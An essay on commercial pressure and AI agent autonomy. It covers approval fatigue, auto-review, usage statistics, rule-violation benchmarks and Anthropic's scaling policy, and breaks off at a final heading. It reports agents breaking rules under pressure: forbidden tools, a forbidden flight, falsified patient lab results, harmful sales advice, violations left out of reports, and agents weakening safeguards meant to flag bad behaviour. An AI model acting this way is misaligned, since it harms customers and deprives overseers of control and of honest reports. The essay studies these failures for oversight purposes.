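On November 11, California's regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Several cars had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It then stopped freeway rides nationwide,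 although the order applied only to California. This was the second freeway pause of the year.

Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). By the end of November it had issued two more recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

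Waymo's safety record is compatible with the freeway ban. An earlier edition of the company's analysis compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and a good record there is weak evidence of how the cars handle construction zones on a freeway. Similarly, an AI agent's long clean record of drafting refunds is weak evidence of how it will perform when a company first lets it pay them. Waymo also showed restraint by giving up freeway revenue in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order didn't apply.

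### Why disasters are a biased sample

People study the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX because both killed people, so such cases are a poor guide to how often commercial pressure causes harm. Suppose companies launch 1,000 automated products and 10 end in disaster, nine of them after heavy commercial pressure. If 900 of the 1,000 launches were under such pressure, the disaster rate is 1% with or without it. If only 500 were, the rate is 1.8% with pressure and 0.2% without, so launches under pressure are nine times as likely to end in disaster. Someone who studied only the 10 disasters couldn't tell the two situations apart.

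Hindsight adds to the problem. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX, and nobody collects that many for a plane that hasn't crashed. Countdown clocks and cost targets are probably common on successful projects too. Engineers also raise many concerns that turn out not to matter, and the one that proved right looks much more obvious after an accident than it did at the time.

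Some companies have also removed safeguards without a disaster. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Airlines gradually eliminated the job as cockpits became more automated, and flying continued to get safer. A list of famous failures leaves out cases like this. Citing Waymo introduces the opposite bias, because people choose it for its good record, and one careful company isn't enough to show that careful companies generally do better.

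The statistical studies of financial strain avoid much of this bias because they include firms that had no accidents. Investigations are better at showing how a particular safeguard works. The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25 but kept its interlocks, and the crew who saved the Lion Air plane faced the same malfunction as the crew who died the next day. These comparisons show that the safeguards mattered, whatever the reason they were missing.

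Only Boeing's records clearly connect a commercial incentive to weaker safeguards, and Boeing was racing a rival to sell a very popular plane. For AECL, Uber and Cruise, the financial motive is an inference from what the companies stood to save or gain. None of the four cases documents a company giving a machine more control because of disappointing returns. But they do show that a company can ignore good evidence of danger even when it isn't in financial trouble.

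### How software agents differ

Companies can repair a software agent much faster than a plane. In August 2017 Boeing learned that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most 737 MAXs, and it planned to wait until 2020 to fix the warning. An AI developer can change an agent for every customer in a day. This makes an early release less dangerous if the developer finds the problem and wants to fix it. But each update makes the agent's earlier safety record less relevant.

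An agent can also run as many copies at once. Only 11 hospitals had a Therac-25, and its six known overdoses took place over about 19 months, so each hospital could believe its case was a mystery. If an agent causes harm once in 100,000 tasks and its copies complete a million tasks a day, it will cause harm about 10 times a day. A developer that collects reports from all its customers could spot the pattern almost immediately, but if it takes a week to notice, there will be about 70 cases. A fault with a common trigger could affect thousands of customers at once.

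Many of an agent's mistakes are reversible, unlike a radiation overdose. A firm can restore an earlier version of a document or cancel a wrong order, so it can reasonably accept more errors in exchange for learning faster. In support of this, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At a million actions a day, though, that would still be 8,000 irreversible ones. Even a reversible mistake does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

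Frequent harmless errors can also worsen approval fatigue. The Therac-25's operators learned to press "proceed" because its malfunctions had almost never hurt anyone.

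## How much autonomy are companies giving agents?

Developers and adopters set the limits on an agent's autonomy, and users choose settings within those limits. The claim about commercial pressure is about the companies, but the best measurements are of individual users, because developers record how people use their products.

### How long agents work alone

Most stretches of unsupervised work are short. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In early 2026 the median was about 45 seconds, and it had barely changed for months. The longest stretches, which had passed 45 minutes, shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because many new users joined and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, this measure can change even when nobody changes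 an agent's permissions.

Harder tasks got less supervision. When customers' own software called Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and experienced users probably bring the harder tasks. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

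Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the explanation that autonomy grows because models improve.

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per instruction from users who seemed to be novices at the task, and about 12 from those who seemed to be experts. The people best able to judge the work therefore delegated the most per instruction, which we wouldn't expect if autonomy came mainly from carelessness.

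The June figures leave out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most autonomy in this kind of use.

### Approval becomes automatic

Coding agents used to ask a person before running most commands, though users could loosen this. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes three settings in an earlier version of Codex: the agent could read files but needed approval for anything else, could act freely within one workspace, or could act freely everywhere. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both added a setting in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

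| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic introduces "auto mode" as an option |
| April 2026 | Codex | OpenAI introduces a similar option, Auto-review |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic makes auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans |
| October 2026 | Most other Claude apps | Anthropic announces the same default for the same plans |

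Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 were within the limits where the agents could already act without approval. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, but a model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the agent found another way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

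Both companies give safety as a reason. People who are tired of prompts turn them off, write rules that let almost everything through, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. For these users, automatic review adds a safeguard.

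The companies also want agents to get more done. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of agents can't stop work every few minutes to wait for permission. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic describes human oversight as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may already have been more productive.

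Neither company mentions revenue. Anthropic announced the new default on August 7, when Codex was growing about four times as fast as Claude Code, so rivalry and disappointing growth could both explain the timing. But Anthropic says it had been testing auto mode for several months, so the testing probably began before the slowdown.

The order in which customers got the new default is weak evidence against a revenue motive. Anthropic started with subscription plans, where longer runs mostly add to its own costs, and stopped charging those customers for the automatic checks. API customers, who pay for what they use, had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. It also left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. In October it promised to email those administrators before changing their default.

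Auto mode is also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI goes through Auto-review. Both companies therefore take the risk they ask customers to take, though their engineers can probably spot and repair a mistake faster than most customers could.

### Do people read what they approve?

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which shows that they read some of what they are shown, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

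A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment by Anthropic. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

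The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers on real projects probably catch more. The decline over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click quickly get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones.

Whether auto mode is safer than human review, and by how much, depends on the reviewer it replaces. In the experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to do the same harm. If developers working on their own projects catch 60%, the agent would have to attempt less than four times as many. A careful reviewer who catches 95% would be safer than auto mode, which would let through more than twice as many dangerous commands.

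Anthropic reported that when it introduced auto mode, the system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was already checking every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

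Researchers outside the two companies have also found that people approve actions too easily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users see more problems and approve more requests.

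Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so their percentages don't describe developers in general. They found that autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work. Individual habits seem to matter a lot, though employers' policies could explain some of the variation. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers mostly wanted reliable agents, but more than half of the answers also called for firm limits, visible activity or actions that people can undo, so safeguards help sell agents to these developers.

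Time pressure can weaken review too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what the consequences could be and how rushed they were. A firm that tightens deadlines to improve its returns could therefore reduce supervision without changing any agent's permissions.

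Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not prevent agents from taking excessive actions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. A person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. Customers currently have few better options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises a review by Michael and Roesner, who examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between repeated approval and automated review that they couldn't inspect.

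### What agent makers offer and publish

Coding agents are unusually well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, and rated each agent's autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale.

Browser agents, which click through websites for a user, mostly worked at the top two levels of autonomy. Two of the five gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. On business platforms, people have close control while they design an agent, but the finished agent often responds to events such as a new email without anyone involved. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously had none.

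Some agents ask for approval only before risky steps such as payments. This fails if the agent doesn't recognise that a step is risky. Joshi describes an early case in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest eggs nearby and it bought a dozen for $31, although OpenAI had said Operator would ask first.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, including test results, isolation and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

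Many other developers build agents on those companies' models and rely on the models' safety reports. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says these developers "tick the AI safety box" without reporting on the agent they have built. Without tests of that agent, outsiders can't estimate its safety margin.

A company may have run the tests without publishing the documents. The researchers used only public information, and the company may share results privately with business customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive responses. The index is also nearly a year old and predates both auto mode and Auto-review.

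Financial pressure doesn't always make companies less open about their agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, even though Anthropic has very large spending commitments. This doesn't show that financial pressure makes a company more open, because large developers also have more staff to write safety reports and face more scrutiny. But the pattern of disclosure suggests that buyers and regulators know least about the agents of smaller developers, which are also the most likely to run short of money.

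### What adopters permit

The fall from 75% to 56% in VentureBeat's surveys on unreviewed changes to live systems may mean that companies postponed autonomy rather than took it away, because much of the 56% consists of plans. Plumb reports that the August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118 for the 56% figure. Of those, 32% already allowed certain low-risk changes without human review, and another 24% were building systems to allow them within a year.

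Chance alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 19 points. If July's sample was the same size as August's and both were random, the true fall would be between about 7 and 31 points. A different mix of job titles doesn't explain it either. People with the final say over AI purchases were more permissive than other respondents in both months, and there were more of them in August, which should have raised the figure. Among them, the share fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

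But the samples weren't random, because each was a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two groups also seem to have been quite different. In the same surveys, the share using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in one month, and so many companies are unlikely to have adopted them that quickly. The respondents also aren't typical of business as a whole, since 84% of their organisations had autonomous agents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of agents in 2025 as still early.

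Many companies that use agents intend to keep a person in charge of changes to live systems. In an August survey, 42% of respondents at such companies expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July, though two monthly surveys can't establish a trend. They had practical reasons to be wary. Among organisations that test their AI before release, 61% of respondents said that at least once in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

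Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so they don't show how common such decisions are. Gusto's case also shows that a company's rules can be a poor guide to what its agents do, because employees may bypass them. In a VentureBeat survey that Plumb links to, 22 of 37 companies that enforce permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials. When agents share a login, it is harder to limit what each one can do or find out which one caused a problem.

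None of these surveys or usage records shows whether adopters with poor returns grant more autonomy, because none matches a company's permissions with its returns on AI. McKinsey's survey comes closest, and its figures suggest that the most successful firms grant more autonomy. A better test would track the share of agent actions that go unreviewed at the same companies before and after a disappointing year. It would also have to measure how carefully people review the rest, because a company in trouble may keep its approval rules but give staff less time to follow them.

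## How much autonomy does the evidence support?

An agent that rarely does serious harm can have a lot of autonomy and still be within its safety margin. But developers publish much more about how often their agents succeed than about how often they do damage, and a high success rate can look like evidence that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the agents that the company's own researchers use. In October, these agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents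 succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn to delegate better and half the tasks are easy, it is 45%, even though the agents haven't improved. Better models probably explain some of the actual rise, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers also complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop".

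The Ruby on Rails project, which maintains free software for building websites, runs its own tests of coding agents and has no model to sell. In August the best performer, Claude Opus 5, passed 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 84% (Ruby on Rails, 2026). If the runs were independent, Opus 5's true pass rate on such tasks could be between about 82% and 97%.

The definition of success can change the result as much as the choice of model. On a coding benchmark hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra solves 69% of the checkpoints by the most lenient count and 16% by the strictest. METR's estimates of how long a task an agent can handle are also lenient, because the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) requires only 50% reliability.

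### Why a success rate can't measure harm

Whether an agent completes a task doesn't determine whether it does harm. In the Rails tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of the wording of the bug report. The refusal left the flaw in place but broke nothing new. Another agent might finish its job but do harm by deleting a colleague's files to make room.

Let q be the share of tasks that succeed, a the rate of serious harm among successes and b the rate among failures. The overall rate of harm is

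H = qa + (1 − q)b

OpenAI's report estimates q, but H also depends on a and b. Suppose q rises from 23% to 46%, as it did for OpenAI's shorter tasks. If agents do harm only when they fail, in 1 of every 1,000 failures, H falls by about 30%, from 0.77 to 0.54 per 1,000 tasks. But if they also do harm in 5 of every 1,000 successes, because they sometimes succeed by breaking a rule, H rises by nearly 50%, from 1.92 to 2.84.

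Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured success and rule-following separately. They tested five models on tasks adapted from three existing benchmarks, plus a medical scenario, in which the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one task, the agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying every train, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception".

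An automated checker scored each agent at each step by the share of rules it followed. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the agent was doing better. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations didn't help; its score under pressure was slightly lower with the check (0.529).

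Llama 3 70B also succeeded slightly more often under pressure, but the other three models became less successful and less safe. The experiment is good evidence that success and safety can move in opposite directions. But all five models are old by now and an unauthorised flight is a minor harm, so it is poor evidence about how often current agents do serious damage.

### When an agent can't finish within the rules

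*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) studied more dangerous choices. It placed 12 models, released between 2024 and mid-2025, in 979 simulated work situations involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or agents that could copy themselves. Combining each situation with six kinds of pressure gave 5,874 scenarios. The agent had a safe tool, a forbidden tool and a warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue.

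A scenario counted as misuse if the agent ever called the forbidden tool. The misuse rate averaged 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end of the sequence. Individual models ranged from 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). When asked, the models almost always acknowledged that the tool was off limits.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of pressure. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first message but up to 156 in the whole sequence, which gave it many more chances to misuse the tool. Pressure still seems to have mattered, because in some models over 90% of the misuse came immediately after a message. Real tools don't fail every time, so 46.9% is not an estimate of the share of real tasks in which an agent would do something dangerous.

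Sehwag and colleagues also compared misuse with a popular ranking of general ability and found almost no correlation (about 0.10). With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result neither supports nor rules out the idea that more capable models are automatically safer.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, isolates one kind of pressure more cleanly. It tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 97 office scenarios in seven invented organisations. In each, the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, such as by paying an invoice that still lacked a second signature. Software checked the logs to see whether the agent had touched the protected item, so the scores don't depend on another AI's judgement.

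Lee and colleagues ran two versions of every task that contained a rule. In one, they told the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. This raised the violation rate for rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations by agents pushed to finish, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. When the user put the same rule in the instructions, the violation rate was much lower, at 4.7% without the push to finish and 8.5% with it.

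Adopters have a reason to tell an agent to keep going, because an agent that stops at 8 p.m. to ask a question gets nothing more done that night. Developers can benefit too, since more calls to the model bring in more revenue under metered pricing. In the experiment, persistence raised the median number of calls from 18 to 40 per run.

The agents in this experiment had nobody to ask, so they could obey the rule only by stopping. An agent that can message a manager might break fewer rules. An adopter's choice of model could matter more than any instructions the adopter writes. When pushed to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of tasks, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%.

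### How a sales target reaches the agent

A company that deploys an agent usually gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation. A manager under pressure to raise revenue may add the sales target to those instructions. The agent may then behave differently, even though its permissions and reviewers stay the same.

Commercial pressure can also use up the safety margin without any increase in autonomy, because a sales target can make the agent itself more likely to cause harm. In the earlier example, an agent with a reviewer let through 0.1 harms a day, against a limit of 0.2. If a new sales target triples the agent's rate of harmful actions, 0.3 a day get through, which is over the limit. The agent's old test record no longer applies either, because the agent was tested under different instructions.

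*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how models respond to such targets. Its 32 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, and in each one the more profitable products were worse for the customer. One AI model played the customer, and eight others each played the sales assistant. Each scenario had five versions, from a neutral prompt to one that called revenue "the only metric" and banned warnings that might put off a buyer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully complied with the harmful instructions), and a score of 7 or more counted as a catastrophic failure.

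Under the most extreme instructions, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater, and five complied more in the more serious scenarios.

Few firms would write instructions as blunt as the most extreme version, and one that did would be partly asking for the result. Milder wording occasionally had the same effect, though. Grok 4.1, told only to mention premium products "when appropriate", helped an influencer market a supplement as an insulin alternative to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. But Mistral Large also failed badly in one conversation with no sales instructions at all, so a sales target isn't the only possible cause. (Such failures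 were rare under the neutral prompt, where the average score was 1.08.)

The judge was also one of the models under test. Human raters largely agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.84), so favouritism is unlikely to explain the zero. A more important limit is that the experiment mainly tested what a sales assistant tells customers, whereas many agents work on files and systems that no customer sees.

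*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; revised in May 2026 to add later models) tested 12 models on that kind of work, using 40 scenarios that each set a performance target. In one, an agent running MiniMax M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. Only 30 qualified, and the agent rewrote the lab results of the other 25. A panel of AI judges scored the severity of each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. Each scenario had one version that demanded the result and another that only made clear how much depended on it. The second version wasn't reliably safer. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25.0% of those runs, compared with 17.5% when the result was demanded.

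The table compares models from four families in the three experiments that tested leading commercial models. The experiments differ, so the percentages can be compared only within a column.

| Model family | Forbidden tool, after rising pressure | Extreme sales instructions | Performance target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12.2% (Sonnet 4) | 0% (Opus 4.5) | 0% (Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 10.5% (o3) | 2% (GPT-5.2) | 21.2% (GPT-5.5) |
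| Gemini | 79.0% (2.5 Pro) | 32% (3 Pro) | 43.8% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | Not tested | 41% (4.1) | 62.8% (4.20) |

Gemini did much worse than Claude in all three, which suggests that a developer's training makes a lasting difference. The claim about weak returns would not predict this ranking, because Google is far richer than Anthropic. Progress over time is less clear. When Li, Fung and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, violations fell in five product families and rose in four.

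These experiments show that a sales target can make an agent more dangerous, but not how many companies write such targets into their agents' instructions, or whether companies with poor returns do so more often.

### From a test score to a rate of harm

All these tests deliberately set the agent's goal against a rule, so their scores are far higher than the rate of harm in ordinary work. Li, Fung and colleagues warn against using theirs to estimate real incident rates. To estimate harm from these scores, a firm would also need to know how often rules and goals conflict in its own work and how much damage a typical violation does.

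Suppose a conflict arises in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the agent breaks the rule in 43.6% of conflicts (the average for persistent agents in *Unfinished-Bench*), and a tenth of those violations do serious harm. The agent then does serious harm about once in 23,000 tasks. If conflicts arise in 1 of every 50 tasks, it does so about once in 1,100. None of these experiments measured how often conflicts arise, so an agent with the same test score could be fairly safe or very unsafe. Such conflicts do happen outside experiments. OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

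Testing conflicts directly can save a lot of time. By the rule of three, a firm that wants to show that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks needs 30,000 clean trials of ordinary work. If it knows that harm comes only from conflicts, and that conflicts arise in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, it only has to show harm in fewer than a tenth of those conflicts. That takes about 30 clean trials that each contain a conflict. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record over 40 scenarios puts its true failure rate below 8.8%, so the model would just pass. But the result applies only to conflicts like the ones in the test, and the firm has to be right about how rare they are. If conflicts arise ten times as often as the firm thinks, harm could also be ten times as frequent.

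### Which tasks can agents do alone?

How much testing an agent needs depends mainly on how much harm its mistakes could do and whether anyone can undo them. The limits in this table are examples, because each firm has to choose its own.

| If the agent makes a mistake | Example | Accepted rate of such mistakes | Clean trials of ordinary work | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | Editing a document with a version history | 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
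| Costly but reversible | Ordering supplies | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Irreversible but limited | Emailing one customer | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | A month |
| Irreversible and severe | Sending patients' records to outsiders | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | Over 8 years |

For low-stakes, reversible work, the evidence supports letting agents act without approval, even if they often fail, while a person checks a sample of their work. OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of the jobs that involved writing serving code, but an agent like that can safely work all night on an isolated machine if nobody uses its code until it passes tests. But an agent that pays 99% of invoices correctly may be unfit to work alone if the other 1% includes large payments to the wrong account.

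A careful adopter could gather enough evidence to let an agent order supplies or email customers on its own. The adopter could require approval at first, cap the size of each order and extend the agent's autonomy as its clean record grows. A developer that pools records from many customers could gather enough evidence much sooner, though the pooled record would be weaker evidence about how the agent handles any one customer's tools and rules.

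For severe, irreversible actions, hardly any adopter can collect enough ordinary trials. Testing only conflicts would cut the number needed to about 3,000 if conflicts arise in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. But a small error in that rate, or a kind of conflict that the tests omit, could invalidate the result. The evidence so far doesn't support letting agents take these actions without approval. Firms can have a careful person approve each one or deny the agent access. Approval works better if firms reserve it for these few cases, because that limits approval fatigue.

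An agent's permissions affect where a task belongs in the table. When an agent writes code on an isolated machine, its mistakes do little harm and can be undone, but the same job is much riskier if the agent also has the password to a live customer database. Developers earn the most from coding agents, so they can sell a lot of autonomy that the evidence supports, as long as customers keep those agents isolated.

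A firm can call a trial clean only if someone has checked what the agent did. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents that broke a rule often didn't mention it in their final reports, so a firm that relies on such reports will undercount the harm. It needs to inspect the logs, as Lee and colleagues did.

These results also suggest two easy safeguards. An adopter can put its most important rules directly in the agent's instructions, since the models broke those far less often than rules in a document. It can also withhold emergency options, such as a command that pushes a change through without approval. Among 178 violations that occurred only when the agent had been told to keep going, the most common method was misusing such an option, with 52 cases.

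## What do developers' safety policies promise when rivals move faster?

A safety policy sets out what a developer must test or put in place before it trains or releases a model. These rules protect the safety margin from commercial pressure only if the company follows them when they cost it money. Several developers have written down in advance when they might relax their rules, and they justify this by saying that a rival might be less careful.

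### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

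Anthropic's safety policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, the company widened this exception in a footnote, stating that it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Other revisions kept the promise but made it less exact. In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, and lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers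 didn't warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but Anthropic will struggle to convince outsiders because it changed the requirement days before it had to meet it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

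Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ a lot in places from its own plans. For AI that could help develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that the AI won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on them.

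Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps this division. The four updates since February mostly concern definitions and oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its mission, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk assessments. But Anthropic must show the fully unredacted assessments to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

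### The collective action problem

Anthropic says it changed the policy because no developer can control the total risk from AI on its own. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.

Whether a pause helps depends on how much it increases the risk from rivals. Suppose a careful developer's models add a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless rival's add 2%. If the careful developer pauses, its customers move to the rival, which uses their money to go faster. The pause removes the careful developer's 0.5%, so it makes the world safer only if the rival's risk rises by less than half a percentage point. Anthropic doesn't estimate this increase in its policy, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it well.

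Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise in anticipation of a future rival, before any actual competitor had forced it to choose. Anthropic also describes its earlier policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, but this overlooks the 2024 footnote, which already contained the exception that version 3.0 made the normal case.

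A reasonable defence of this is that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody and may mislead people who rely on it. The new policy also adds duties that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if its contribution looks small next to that of other companies' models.

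Anthropic also has to publish safety goals and grade its progress on them. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and improve transparency. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic met one of them almost three months early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, a goal it had been only moderately confident of reaching.

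### When does Anthropic still have to wait?

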